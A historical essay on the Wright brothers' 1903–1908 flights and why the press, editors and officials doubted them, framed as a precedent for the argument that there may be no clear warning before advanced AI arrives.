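# Disbelief in the Wright Brothers' Flights as a "No Fire Alarm" Precedent for Advanced AI

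## What the Wrights flew between 1903 and 1908, and who could see it

Wilbur and Orville Wright, brothers who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled, sustained flights in a powered, heavier-than-air machine on 17 December 1903. Within two years they could stay up for more than half an hour. Until 1908, most of the world did not accept that they had flown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, used the lag as an example in a 2017 essay arguing that no clear signal will warn people when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks) is close. Others tell the fuller story to make the related point that the world can fail to recognise a capability even after someone has demonstrated it. Recognition here means general acceptance that the capability exists, not agreement on how much it matters.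 Whether such a failure is possible, and whether it happened in the Wrights' case, depends in good part on what the brothers flew, on which days, and who was near enough to see.

### Aeroplanes and airships

By 1904 the public already knew of one kind of flying machine, the airship, but it was a poor guide to what the Wrights were flying. An airship is a balloon with an engine and a rudder. Its bag of gas makes the whole craft as light as the air it displaces, so it floats without power and the engine only has to push it along. If the engine stops, the crew drift. An aeroplane is far heavier than the air it displaces. *Wrights Respond* (Wright and Wright, 1906) gives the weight of the brothers' 1905 machine as about 925 pounds with its operator. An aeroplane stays up only while its wings move through the air fast enough to lift it, and the pilot has to balance it constantly.

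The Wrights kept losing that balance in turns. In *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane*, an article for The Century Magazine, Wright and Wright (1908) recalled that the machine would sometimes roll over sideways while circling, whatever the operator did, though in straight flight he could have righted it in an instant. They did not fully cure the fault until the end of September 1905. Flying round a field was therefore close to the hardest thing they had to learn, but it seemed hardly worth mentioning to anyone who could compare it only with airships. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, had steered an airship round the Eiffel Tower in 1901. *The Wright Brothers* (Kelly, 1943), a biography that Orville read in manuscript, describes a Dayton newspaper editor who heard that one of the brothers had just flown for nearly five minutes, thought of Santos-Dumont over Paris, and saw nothing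 to print.

Like the editor, most lay people of the time did not understand the difference between airships and aeroplanes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. The organisers of the 1904 World's Fair in St. Louis did little to clarify it, since their flying contest offered the same grand prize for both. In June of that year Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer, older glider experimenter and the brothers' main correspondent, reported in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1904) that Santos-Dumont was about to reach New York with his latest airship. Wilbur replied in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1904) that he and Orville had nearly decided to enter and ought to get round the course in eighteen or twenty minutes. Their best flight of the season at that point was 225 feet. They later dropped the idea, and the organisers cancelled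 the race.

This confusion complicates the story of disbelief. A reader in 1904 could fully believe a report that two men in Ohio had flown around a pasture and still not realize that anything new had happened.

### The flight record

Popular accounts disagree on some of the dates and times. The safest guide is *Wilbur & Orville Wright* (Renstrom, 2003), a chronology and flight log that NASA reissued for the centenary of the first flight. Arthur Renstrom, a reference librarian, compiled the log for 1903 to 1905 from the brothers' own diaries.

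The Wrights made four flights on 17 December 1903, from the sands near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, into a stiff headwind. Orville went first and covered 120 feet in 12 seconds. Wilbur then flew about 175 feet in roughly the same time, Orville a little over 200 feet in 15 seconds, and Wilbur, at noon, 852 feet in 59 seconds. Soon afterwards a gust rolled the machine over and wrecked it. Five local men watched, three of them from the nearby life-saving station. The brothers had invited everyone living within five or six miles, but they recalled that not many were willing to stand in a December wind to watch a flying machine they expected to fail like others before it.

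In 1904 the Wrights moved to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture about eight miles from Dayton, with a new and heavier machine. Progress was slow. They made 105 starts between late May and early December but spent only 49 minutes in the air in total, and many of the early starts ended within a few hundred feet. Winds at the pasture were light, so in September they began to use a catapult, which pulled the machine up to speed with a weight dropped from a derrick. Wilbur flew a half circle on 15 September and the first complete circle on 20 September. The later date is secure because Wright and Wright gave it in their 1906 report. By the end of the season each brother had made one flight of about five minutes.

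The 1905 season began no better. On 14 July the machine dived into the ground and threw Orville out through the broken upper wing, but he was unhurt. The brothers enlarged the front and rear rudders, moved them further from the wings, and learned how to recover when the machine lost speed in a turn. Their flights then lengthened from minutes to more than half an hour in ten days.

| Date | Place | Distance | Time | Note |
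|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Dec 1903 | near Kitty Hawk | 852 ft | 59 s | longest of the day's four flights |
| 20 Sept 1904 | Huffman Prairie | about 4,900 ft | 1 min 36 s | first complete circle |
| 9 Nov 1904 | Huffman Prairie | 2¾ miles | 5 min 4 s | almost four circles |
| 26 Sept 1905 | Huffman Prairie | 11⅛ miles | 18 min 9 s | fuel ran out |
| 29 Sept 1905 | Huffman Prairie | 12 miles | 19 min 55 s | fuel ran out |
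| 30 Sept 1905 | Huffman Prairie | about 10 miles | 17 min 15 s | bearing overheated |
| 3 Oct 1905 | Huffman Prairie | 15¼ miles | 25 min 5 s | bearing overheated |
| 4 Oct 1905 | Huffman Prairie | 20¾ miles | 33 min 17 s | bearing overheated |
| 5 Oct 1905 | Huffman Prairie | 24⅕ miles | 38 min 3 s | fuel ran out |
| 16 Oct 1905 | Huffman Prairie | 0.6 mile | 1 min 5 s | one circle; last flight until 1908 |
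| 6 May 1908 | near Kitty Hawk | 1,008 ft | 22 s | first flight after the pause |

The times for the long flights of 1905 are the Wrights' own, but the time for 5 October needs some defence because at least five versions are in circulation. Two weeks after the flight, Wilbur Wright (1905) reported 38,956 metres in 38 minutes 3 seconds in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*. Renstrom gives 39 minutes 23⅘ seconds in his chronology and 59 minutes 23⅘ seconds in his log. The 59 must be a misprint, because it would mean an average speed of under 25 miles an hour, while Renstrom gives 38, and because the flights in his log add up to his total for the season (about 3 hours 40 minutes) only if this one lasted 38 or 39 minutes. *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1916) has "thirty minutes three seconds", which looks like Wilbur's figure with the "eight" missing, and American Heritage's *A Machine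 of Practical Utility* (2024) rounds up to 40 minutes.

That leaves a gap of about eighty seconds between Wilbur's letter and Renstrom's chronology, and there is a gap of about a minute for 3 October. Different stopwatches probably account for both, since the pilot and at least one person on the ground timed each flight (Frautschy, 2005, *The First Practical Airplane*). Thirty-eight minutes is the better figure because Wilbur wrote it at the time and it fits the speed.

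The distances are also uncertain. Wright and Wright explained that they measured them with an anemometer, an instrument fixed to the machine that records how much air has gone past. On straight flights in calm air, its readings agreed closely with the distance over the ground. The brothers could not make a close comparison for circling flights because nobody could trace the exact path. The 24 miles is therefore the brothers' own measurement of distance through the air. Even allowing for a large error, that flight was many times longer than any they made in 1904.

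### Huffman Prairie as a place to be seen from

The pasture was about a hundred acres of old swamp, full of grassy hummocks and fenced with barbed wire, with cattle and horses inside. The Dayton, Springfield and Urbana electric interurban railway ran along one side and had a stop, Simms Station, next to the field. Its cars passed every hour. The Dayton–Springfield turnpike also ran by the pasture and met another road at the corner, and tenant farmers lived and worked within sight.

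Trees may have blocked some of the view of the field, although it looks exposed on a map. Wilbur Wright wrote that trees skirted it on the west and north, and in one of the brothers' photographs from November 1904 a line of trees marks the turnpike and the electric railway. Kelly says that the machine flew only 10 or 15 feet up much of the time, and only occasionally as high as 50. At 10 or 15 feet, it would often have been below the treetops for anyone looking from the road. The flight of 4 October 1905, at 40 to 60 feet, would have been much easier to see.

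The brothers also timed their flights to avoid passing interurban cars and put their first shed as far from Simms Station as the field allowed, according to *What Dreams We Have*, the National Park Service's history of their work in Dayton. Wilbur said that by waiting until no car was in sight they could fly for ten or fifteen minutes "in almost perfect secrecy, except for the neighbors". Kelly writes that they took this precaution at first but then found it unnecessary, because few passengers paid any attention. The two accounts may describe different months. Wilbur's deserves more weight because it is earlier and comes from one of the pilots, though the precaution must have become harder to keep as flights grew longer, since a thirty-eight-minute flight left much less margin between hourly cars than a fifteen-minute one.

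There was also little flying to see. The brothers spent roughly four and a half hours in the air at Huffman Prairie over the two seasons. Almost two thirds of that time, according to a sum of the entries in Renstrom's log, fell in the ten days from 26 September to 5 October 1905. Somebody who rode past every working day for two years could easily have seen only a shed, a derrick and two men making repairs.

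The neighbours regularly saw the machine fly. The Beard family lived across the turnpike, and whenever it came down hard Mrs Beard sent or brought a bottle of liniment. Amos Root, who published a magazine for beekeepers, drove about 175 miles from Medina, Ohio, and saw the first circle. The general manager of the interurban line once had his car stopped so he and his chief engineer could get out and watch. Amos Stauffer, a farmer who was cutting corn in the next field on 5 October, said afterwards of the machine, "I thought it would never stop." About a dozen people stood along the fence that day.

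Hardly any of these people knew much about flight. Wright and Wright say that Chanute saw one powered flight near Dayton in October 1904. It lasted 24 seconds and ended in a damaging landing. Renstrom thinks Charles Manly, an engineer who had worked on the Smithsonian Institution's unsuccessful aeroplane, probably watched flights in early October 1905. That November, Manly told the Aero Club of New York about the brothers' flights around their field.

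The Wrights' own counts of their witnesses vary. In March 1906 they told the Aero Club of America that the flights had been "made in private" and named seventeen people who had seen one or more, among them a bank president, an assistant city auditor, two druggists and a plumber. Kelly says they had a fuller list of about sixty. In September 1908, replying to newspapers that called the flights a mystery, they said that the ground was open on every side and that everyone for miles around had seen the flights, along with "several hundred others". They had reason to stress privacy in 1906 and openness in 1908. The figure of about sixty is the most reliable because it has names attached. The several hundred may be true if it includes people who caught a glimpse from a passing car.

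None of the flights was a public demonstration, announced in advance and open to any observer. The closest attempt was in May 1904, when the brothers invited the press and the machine failed to fly properly. Eyewitness evidence was therefore limited to a few dozen people, most of whom had no reason to write to anyone about it.

### The pause, October 1905 to May 1908

After flying a single circle on 16 October 1905, the Wrights did not fly again until 6 May 1908. All their flying near Dayton between 1903 and 1908 took place from 26 May 1904 to 16 October 1905, so accounts that have them flying there "from 1904 to 1908" are wrong. They spent the more than two and a half years without flying building machines and engines and looking for a buyer. They wanted to be committed to a buyer before they showed what they had.

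Until October 1905, a determined sceptic could in principle have taken the interurban to Simms Station and waited for a flight. After that there were no flights to see, but a sceptic could still question the witnesses. In December 1906 a sceptic could also look at one of the Wrights' engines at a New York exhibition, though this would have shown only that they could build engines.

The Wrights returned to the Kitty Hawk area to resume flying, with the 1905 machine altered so that the pilot and a passenger could sit upright. Renstrom counts twenty-two flights between 6 and 14 May 1908. On the last day they carried their first passenger, a Dayton mechanic named Charles Furnas. Wilbur then flew alone for about five miles before he hit the ground at speed, which ended the trials. By then newspaper reporters had come to the coast and were watching from a distance.

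## The case that people refused to believe the evidence

Fred Kelly was a young reporter based about eleven miles from Huffman Prairie when the Wrights were flying there, and he ignored the story. He later became Orville's authorised biographer and argued that people had good evidence of the flights but would not believe it. In *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, Kelly (1940) pointed out that the brothers flew over an open field beside a public road, invited reporters to their first trial there and turned no visitors away. On this view, editors missed the story because they "knew" flight was impossible, and afterwards excused themselves by calling the Wrights secretive.

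Centennial of Flight's *Wright Brothers Bibliography* lists Kelly's article in Harper's Magazine for August 1940, though an online copy is dated August 1955. The earlier date must be right, because Kelly quotes recent conversations with Orville, who died in 1948. Kelly still wrote it about thirty-five years after the flights, largely from what people told him.

The article also has errors that anyone can check against the flight log. Kelly credits Orville with the first full circle, which Wilbur flew. He also dates a joke in the humorous weekly Puck, about an inventor who will fly as soon as he can get the laws of gravitation repealed, to two weeks after the 24-mile flight. Puck printed it in October 1904, almost a year before that flight. Kelly's book gives the right year, and Orville's checking probably helped. But Orville was not neutral, because the press deserved less of the blame if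 the brothers had been secretive.

### Newcomb and the experts

Kelly traced the disbelief to scientists, especially Simon Newcomb, the most eminent American astronomer of the day. Newcomb published an article on flying machines in The Independent, a weekly magazine, on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the first flights. According to Kelly, the article persuaded editors that flying was impossible, so they would not report that someone had done it.

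Newcomb reprinted a version of his argument against flying machines in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, a 1906 collection of his essays. He accepted that a tilted surface will carry any weight if it moves through the air fast enough. But he doubted that anyone could land such a machine, since a pilot who slowed down would begin to fall, and he thought that any engine breakdown would be fatal.

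His deeper objection was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2 × 2 × 2) but its wing area by only four (2 × 2), so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. A model that can fly round a room carrying a button might therefore never be scaled up into a machine that can carry a man.

The Wrights already had answers to both objections. An aeroplane whose engine stops can keep up its speed by gliding down, and the brothers had made many hundreds of glides before they fitted an engine. The rule about size applies only to enlarged copies of a single design, as Newcomb himself noted. The brothers had run into this problem as boys, when they built bigger copies of a toy helicopter and the biggest would not fly.

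Newcomb was also asking only what people could build with existing materials and knowledge, and he thought a new discovery might change the answer. Todayinsci, a website of science quotations, has a line from the 1903 article in which he called it "quite likely" that people in the twentieth century would see the natural forces needed to fly between continents. His 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy*, has a much more categorical sentence, which calls the demonstration against practical flight as complete as any could be. Newcomb explained in the book that he had taken the essay mainly from The Independent but partly from McClure's Magazine, so readers in October 1903 may not have seen that sentence. He reprinted the essay after the Wrights had flown 24 miles, which is better evidence for Kelly than the original article.

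Some editors certainly read Newcomb. A Utah newspaper summarised his article in *The Prospects for Flying* and called the outlook very gloomy from the professor's standpoint. But opinion was divided. University of Houston's *The Hidden Wright Brothers* cites the historian Roger Bilstein as saying that people at the turn of the century were confident aeroplanes were coming. Scientific American's *Myths about the Wright Brothers* says it is untrue that people took the brothers for cranks because everyone knew flying was impossible, but the magazine is not a neutral source, because it had doubted the brothers itself.

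### What the papers printed in 1903

If editors refused on principle to print news of flight, they should have refused in December 1903. Many did. H. P. Moore, a young reporter in Norfolk, Virginia, got wind of the Kitty Hawk flights and offered the story to twenty-one newspapers. Kelly says that five bought it and only two of those printed it the next morning. In Dayton, Lorin Wright took the news to Frank Tunison, who handled telegraph news for the Dayton Journal and also represented the Associated Press. Tunison told him that fifty-seven seconds was not news, though fifty-seven minutes might have been. (The telegraph had turned 59 seconds into 57.)

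The Dayton Evening Herald still ran the story on its front page on 18 December, under the headline "DAYTON BOYS FLY AIRSHIP", as the Springfield News-Sun recounts. The Dayton Daily News printed a fairly accurate report the same day, on page 8 of a later edition, quoting Orville's telegram. *Did the Dayton Daily News Fail to Carry the Story* (2014) reproduces the report. Historians who looked only at the early edition missed it. Young (1970), in *Here's How It Was Really Reported*, defended the Journal by saying it printed the first accurate account, but that account appeared a day later, on 19 December.

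National magazines followed within weeks. *Collecting Wright Brother First Flight Magazines* (2025) lists reports in Scientific American on 26 December, Harper's Weekly on 2 January and Collier's on 23 January, the last titled "A Flying Machine That Actually Flies". All three repeated Moore's invented claim that the machine had flown three miles. Even The Independent, which had published Newcomb, was so eager for the story that in February it ran an article under Wilbur's name that he had not written, and it had to apologise twice.

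The early coverage was more credulous than doubtful. Editors who reported a three-mile flight, when the longest was 852 feet, had not refused to believe in flight. The false figure would also have made the Wrights' next news, from May 1904, seem like a step backwards to readers who had believed it.

### The press trial of May 1904

On 23 May 1904 about a dozen reporters came to Huffman Prairie at the brothers' invitation. Kelly gave two conflicting accounts of what happened. In the article, he writes that about fifty people watched in a light wind as the machine hopped about sixty feet. In the book, he writes that about thirty-five people were there, and that a strong wind suddenly dropped and the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. He places the sixty-foot hop on the next day, in front of the two or three reporters who had returned. The biographer Ian Mackersey, quoted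 in *Amos I. Root Much A Buzz About the Wright Brothers* (2016), also writes that the machine flopped off the end of the track on the first day. In both of Kelly's versions, no reporter saw a real flight, and none came back after these attempts.

These reporters had little evidence to disbelieve. They saw an engine misfire, and according to the book, those who came back still wrote friendly articles. The brothers told them they would be welcome at any time, but the machine did not fly a circle until September, long after the reporters had lost interest. They deserve some blame for judging the machine on two bad days.

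The Wrights also attached conditions to the invitation, asking for no photographs and no sensational reports. Kelly mentions these requests in the book but not in the article. The charge of secrecy was already in print in June 1904, before anyone had a missed story to explain, so editors did not invent it years later to cover their embarrassment. Scientific American's *We Flew 100 Feet—Really We Did* (1904) reported a trial on 26 May, adding that "great secrecy was maintained" and that few people had seen it. The charge was unfair so soon after an open invitation.

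### Dayton in 1904 and 1905

Kelly's best witness was Dan Kumler, city editor of the Dayton Daily News in those years. Passengers who had seen the flights from interurban cars used to come to his office to ask why the paper had nothing about them, and enough people came to be a nuisance. "We just didn't believe it," Kumler told Kelly, and added that the Wrights had been terribly secretive. Kelly asked how anyone could be secretive about flying over an open field. Kumler grinned and said that he and his colleagues had been "just plain dumb". James Cox, who owned the paper, also admitted that none of them had believed the reports.

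Kumler was an old man when he gave this account, and his questioner plainly wanted a particular answer. Still, people rarely invent stories that make them look foolish, and Cox agreed with him. If Kumler remembered correctly, the newspaper's response is hard to call anything but refusal, because several people with no stake told it what they had seen a few miles from its office and it did not send anyone to look.

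It did not last, though. In early October 1905 the Wrights asked William Fouts, a Dayton druggist who had watched a flight, to keep quiet about it. He apparently told people anyway. On the afternoon of 5 October Kumler's own paper reported that the Wrights were making sensational flights every day, and the Cincinnati Post carried the news the next day. A fairly large crowd went out to the pasture, found nothing happening, and mostly concluded the reports were exaggerated.

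When a Dayton paper finally printed the news, local people believed it enough to travel eight miles to see a flight, but the brothers had stopped flying. Kelly says that the Wrights had planned one more flight, of over an hour, but thought it prudent to quit before the growing number of spectators learned how the machine worked. This account, from Kelly's own book, seriously weakens his claim that the brothers were not secretive. John Tomlinson, a reporter on the rival Journal, evidently thought there might be something to see, because he then offered $50, about three weeks' pay for a good mechanic, for the date of the next flight.

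Luther Beard, the Journal's managing editor, made a different mistake. He was the editor who heard of a five-minute flight and thought of Santos-Dumont. He often rode the interurban with the brothers and felt sorry for them, because they seemed decent young men who were wasting their time. When some schoolchildren told him that the Wrights had flown all the way round the field, he asked Orville, who said they often did that and changed the subject. Beard believed him but took his manner to mean that it was not important. Kelly's article gives Wilbur some of the lines that his book gives Orville, so the exact words are doubtful, but Beard accepts in both versions that the flights took place.

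Kelly himself, while working in the Journal's branch office at Xenia, noticed an item about the Wrights in a weekly from a village near the field. He did not look into it because he was sure it was nonsense. One text of the book says he reasoned that the story would surely be in the Dayton papers if it were true. That clause is missing from both the article and the 1943 text, so he may have added it later as an explanation.

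True or not, the account shows how doubt could reinforce itself. Kumler would not print what his callers told him, and reporters elsewhere then took the silence of papers like his as evidence that nothing had happened. Scientific American made the same inference in 1906. This resembles what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people take one another's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

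### Amos Root's report

Amos Root, a beekeeping publisher who watched the first circular flight, published much better evidence than rumour in his magazine, Gleanings in Bee Culture. Root (1905) gave the date of that flight and a duration for the season's longest flight that matches the Wrights' own log to the second. He described the single-rail track, the iron weights on the machine's nose that stopped it bobbing up and down, and the way it banked in turns. He also compared it to a locomotive with white wings climbing towards him, and included several moral lessons for young readers.

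According to Kelly, Root sent Scientific American a marked copy of his story and offered to let it reprint the story for free. The editor replied that the copy had not arrived, so Root sent another, which the editor ignored. This episode fits the refusal view well. The magazine had already reported the Wrights' first flights, and it could easily have checked Root's story by writing to the witnesses, as it finally did in 1906. Yet in December 1905 it still gave the brothers' best flight as just over half a mile.

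Kelly leaves out the opening of Root's article, where Root says that for the first time in his life he had been "under a promise of secrecy", at the Wrights' request. His letters in *Amos I. Root Much A Buzz About the Wright Brothers* show that two days after the first circle he was already asking what harm a little write-up could do. He offered to leave out the names and the place. In October Wilbur persuaded him not even to hint in print that he had a secret. The brothers didn't let him publish until just before Christmas, when the experiments for the year were probably over. Anyone who read the report then had to wait until the following summer to see a flight.

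### The War Department

In January 1905 the Wrights wrote to their congressman, R. M. Nevin, offering the government either finished machines at a contract price or all their technical knowledge with a licence to use their patents. They cited their 1904 flights and described the machine as fit for practical use. Southern Methodist University's online transcription of the correspondence includes a letter from Nevin to the Secretary of War, William Taft, that strengthens Kelly's case. Nevin wrote that he had been sceptical until people who had seen the experiments convinced him, and he asked that an officer let the brothers demonstrate the machine.

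The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it could not pay for experiments, though nobody had asked it to. It added that, judging by the Wrights' letter, their machine did not appear to have reached "the stage of practical operation", although the Wrights had told the Board that it had. The Board ignored Nevin's suggestion of a demonstration.

The brothers tried again on 9 October, four days after the 24-mile flight. They offered the Army a machine that it would have to accept only after the machine flew at least 25 miles in a trial. The Board repeated its paragraph about experiments almost word for word and asked for drawings to judge whether the machine was practical. The Wrights asked what performance the Board would require and offered proof of their ability whenever it wanted. The Board declined to set any requirements and said it would take no further action until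 someone showed it a machine that could fly level and carry an operator.

This is the strongest part of Kelly's case because it rests on documents from 1905 instead of memories from 1940. But the Board probably did not weigh the Wrights' claim and judge it false. Kelly thought it had filed their letters with those from inventors of perpetual motion machines. If so, nobody with the power to decide had properly read them. The Board's last condition was insulting, since the Wrights had offered proof, but it was not unreasonable to want to see a machine fly before dealing with its makers.

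### Not hearing, not understanding and not believing

Kelly divided the disbelievers into those who thought the flights had not happened and those who thought they did not matter. Many people belong in neither group because they had never heard of the Wrights. When Root told his Sunday-school class about the Kitty Hawk flights in February 1904, the boys had to ask who the brothers were. Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman, had not heard of them either when he received a cable from Paris in December 1905 asking him to investigate their "claims."

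Others heard the news and missed its importance. Beard is the clearest case, and Tunison, who is remembered for turning the story down, may be another. He reportedly accepted that the flight lasted fifty-seven seconds and objected only that this was too short. Some people who saw the machine in the air also failed to see what it meant. Root thought that those who glimpsed it saw the brothers as another Darius Green, the boy in a comic poem who builds himself wings and crashes.

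The remaining people heard the claim, understood it and judged it false. Kumler and Cox said they had done so, and so did Kelly. The clearest later examples come from May 1908, when the Wrights were flying again near Kitty Hawk. A local reporter wired an offer of the story to the Cleveland Leader, but the telegraph editor refused to pay even for the telegram and told him to "cut out the wild-cat stuff". Byron Newton of the New York Herald then hid in the woods for four days with several other correspondents and watched the flights. The Herald printed his dispatches, but a leading magazine, Kelly reports, returned his article with the comment that it did not "seem to qualify either as fact or fiction". The magazine had an experienced reporter's account of what he had seen, so a lack of evidence can hardly have been the reason.

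## The case that doubters were waiting for evidence

The magazine that rejected Byron Newton's article in 1908 had an eyewitness account to judge. Most people who doubted the Wrights before then had only heard of an astonishing machine whose inventors would neither show it nor publish a picture of it. On the missing-evidence view, they were right to wait. *Wrong about the Wright brothers* (2020), a blog post about the press coverage, argues that the scepticism was justified and ended soon after the flights were confirmed.

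### What the Wrights kept back

The brothers' own letters contradict Kelly's denial that they were secretive. At their camp in November 1903 they talked of giving any success "all the publicity possible", but two months later Chanute was puzzled to find they had changed their minds. Wilbur Wright had just told him that they were "entirely justified" in keeping their discoveries to themselves, since they had "paid the freight". Their new patent lawyer also advised them to keep quiet about the machine's details, according to the National Park Service. He had them base the application on their 1902 glider so that they could get a patent without demonstrating a powered machine.

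By October 1904 the brothers had decided to keep their experiments "strictly secret for the present", as Wilbur Wright put it, and the next spring they looked for a more secluded field. When the Dayton Daily News reported the long flights later in 1905, Wilbur blamed friends "whom we unwisely permitted to witness some of the flights". The brothers had asked others besides Fouts, the druggist, to keep quiet. In November 1905 Wilbur wrote of releasing their friends from an "obligation to keep secret the results of the season's experiments".

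Kelly was right in the narrower sense that the Wrights did not chase people away from the fence, and the neighbours saw everything. But the Wrights discouraged talk, which for anyone outside Dayton had much the same effect as chasing people away.

Chanute advised the Wrights to accept publicity about what the machine could do and keep only its construction secret. From November 1905 they partly followed this advice. They sent distances and times to contacts in London and Paris and to a German magazine's correspondent in New York, and Wilbur allowed Chanute to report their performances as long as he described the machine only as an aeroplane. But they told Sidney Hollands, an English correspondent, that they had been "compelled to refuse all requests for photographs". In November 1906 they announced that they would not fly in public because it might endanger a sale.

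Patents explain only part of this. Wilbur knew by December 1905 that the American patent office had allowed all their claims, and the patent was granted in May 1906, but the brothers did not fly again for two more years. In the letter that mentions the claims, he still hoped to sell the invention "as a strict secret". From then on, the sale seems to have mattered more to them than the patent.

### Weaver's inquiry and the French Aero Club

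The brothers' figures reached the French public on 30 November 1905, when the Paris sports daily L'Auto printed a letter they had written to Georges Besançon, editor of the aviation magazine L'Aérophile. Members of the Aéro-Club de France argued about it that night. One member, the American businessman and balloonist Frank Lahm, cabled his relatives in Ohio to check the story, which is why his brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, was in Dayton on 3 December.

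Weaver had trouble finding the Wrights. Kelly says they were not in the city directory and the hotel clerk had never heard of them. Orville then took Weaver to see witnesses. At the home of C. S. Billman, who worked for a savings and loan company, a four-year-old boy answered Weaver's question about flying machines by running around the room making propeller noises. Weaver remarked that the boy couldn't be a bribed witness. He also questioned the Beards, Amos Stauffer and Fouts. He cabled Lahm that he had verified the claims completely, and sent a long letter three days later.

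Lahm read the letter to the club's aviation committee on 29 December. According to Kelly, whose account is based on what Lahm later wrote and told friends, only four people in the room believed the letter, and they hardly dared to say so. One member could not accept that every journalist in America had missed such a story. Another asked who was financing the brothers. Members agreed that Weaver was honest but insisted that someone had fooled him, since they "knew" that nobody could fly on twelve horsepower.

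The technical objection was wrong and out of date. Twelve horsepower was roughly the output of the 1903 engine. The 1905 engine produced about twenty, judging from Renstrom's comparison of it with its successor. The Wrights had also written to Besançon that a well-designed machine could carry 30 kilograms per horsepower. At that rate, twenty horsepower would carry 600 kilograms, more than the roughly 420 kilograms that the 1905 machine weighed with its operator.

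The meeting counts against the view that doubters were waiting for evidence, because the committee had an investigator's report with named witnesses and still said no. But the report was a translated letter from a stranger, with no photograph. Robert Coquelle of L'Auto, who went to Dayton after Weaver, had also just published a much worse report. He had come away convinced, but he embellished his articles so heavily that one club member said they almost made him wonder whether the Wrights existed.

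### *Scientific American* in 1906

Two weeks later the doubts appeared in Scientific American, the leading American popular science magazine. Its article *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (1906) listed the flights the brothers had reported to France and called them "alleged experiments". Some copies of the article are dated 13 January 1905, and Van Hare (2016), a post with the same title, repeats that date. The year must be 1906, as in the Centennial of Flight bibliography, because the article discusses flights made in autumn 1905.

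The editors had already credited the Wrights with the first successful flight in 1903, but they could not accept a flight of 38 kilometres when the best model built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had never flown more than a mile. They complained that the brothers would not substantiate the claim or fly in public. They also wondered why anyone with such a machine would offer it to France for a million francs before offering it at home.

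That last question had a good answer, since the Wrights had offered the machine to their own government twice in 1905, but the magazine's readers had no way of knowing it. Five weeks before the article, Wilbur had told Chanute that "complete suppression" was the best course for the brothers' correspondence with the War Department.

In March 1906 the Wrights sent the Aero Club of America a statement naming seventeen witnesses. The club had asked for it after one of its members, the engineer William Hammer, visited Dayton and reported that the claims were true. The *Scientific American* editors then sent all seventeen witnesses a list of eleven questions, and eleven people replied, according to the Centennial of Flight bibliography. Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), published on 7 April, reported the results and printed one reply in full. A week later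 the magazine published a letter from Chanute confirming the flights. On 15 December it ran an editorial on the brothers' work, which the same bibliography lists as "Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane".

This is the best single piece of evidence for the missing-evidence view, because people who would not believe good evidence would not have changed their minds as the editors did. The editors moved from open suspicion to acceptance in twelve weeks on testimony alone, while the machine sat in pieces in Dayton.

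It is less clear that the magazine's editors had to wait for the Wrights to send a list of witnesses. Weaver's letter, which named several witnesses, had appeared in Paris newspapers on 31 December and 1 January, and Root had sent the magazine his own report a year earlier. The editors blamed the brothers for naming only a few witnesses, but a few would have been enough to start with.

### What the silence of the newspapers was worth

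The January article relied most on the argument the committee member had made in Paris. The editors wrote that American reporters will come down the chimney if someone locks the door, so if the flights were real, reporters would have found out about them long ago.

How good an argument this was depends on how likely reporters were to miss real flights. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the odds are 1 to 4 that the long flights took place, a probability of 20%. If there were no flights, the newspapers were certain to be silent about them. If there were flights, silence had some smaller probability, and the reader should multiply the starting odds by it:

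new odds = (1/4) × (chance that real flights go unreported)

With a 5% chance, the odds fall to 1 to 80, and the reader should be almost sure that the story is false. With an 80% chance, the odds are still 1 to 5, or about 17%, and the silence should barely change the reader's mind. These numbers are illustrative, but two sensible people whose estimates differed this much could read the same newspapers and disagree badly.

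The 5% figure was not foolish, because even Chanute, who believed the Wrights completely, had been convinced that a reporter would find them. In October 1905 he called it "a perfect marvel" that they had stayed out of the papers so long.

But about 80% was closer to the truth. Most of the flying took place in ten days, the brothers asked witnesses not to talk, and the Dayton editors who heard about it weren't interested. Almost all of the several hundred American newspapers that stayed silent relied on Dayton for news of Dayton, so their silence did not amount to several hundred failed searches. An editor in New York could not have known most of this and might reasonably have settled on 50%, which gives odds of 1 to 8.

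The editors' real mistake was to assume that nothing had been published about the flights. Root had published an eyewitness report, and papers in Dayton and Cincinnati had carried the news in October 1905. Wire services had cabled the brothers' Paris letter back to American papers in December. The *New York Times* ran a report based on one of Root's articles on 7 January, six days before *Scientific American* asked why nobody had heard anything.

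Witnesses should have moved the odds the other way. If real flights had a 50% chance of producing several named witnesses with no obvious motive to lie, and a hoax had a 5% chance, such witnesses multiply the odds by ten. The reader at 1 to 5 moves to 2 to 1 in favour of the flights, but the reader at 1 to 80 moves only to 1 to 8. That second reader could hear about Weaver's witnesses and still doubt the flights in good faith, but even at 1 to 8 it was worth writing to Ohio to inquire.

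### People who believed early

Some well-informed people believed the Wrights before 1908. Chanute had seen only one flight, of 24 seconds, but he knew the brothers and their methods. Ferdinand Ferber, a French artillery captain who built gliders and called himself a disciple of the Wrights, asked them the price of a powered machine in May 1905. According to the Centennial of Flight bibliography, the British Automotor Journal expressed confidence in the flights on 30 December 1905. The Paris committee had shouted Lahm down the day before.

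Lieutenant Colonel John Capper of the British Army believed even earlier. He visited Dayton in October 1904, and although the Wrights did not let him see the machine, they explained how it worked and showed him photographs of it in flight. According to the National Park Service history, he found this convincing and recommended the Wrights enthusiastically to his superiors. The War Office wanted someone to watch a flight before it went further, and gave the job to its military attaché in Washington, who then spent eight months in Mexico. By the time he asked to see the machine, in November 1905, the Wrights had stopped flying.

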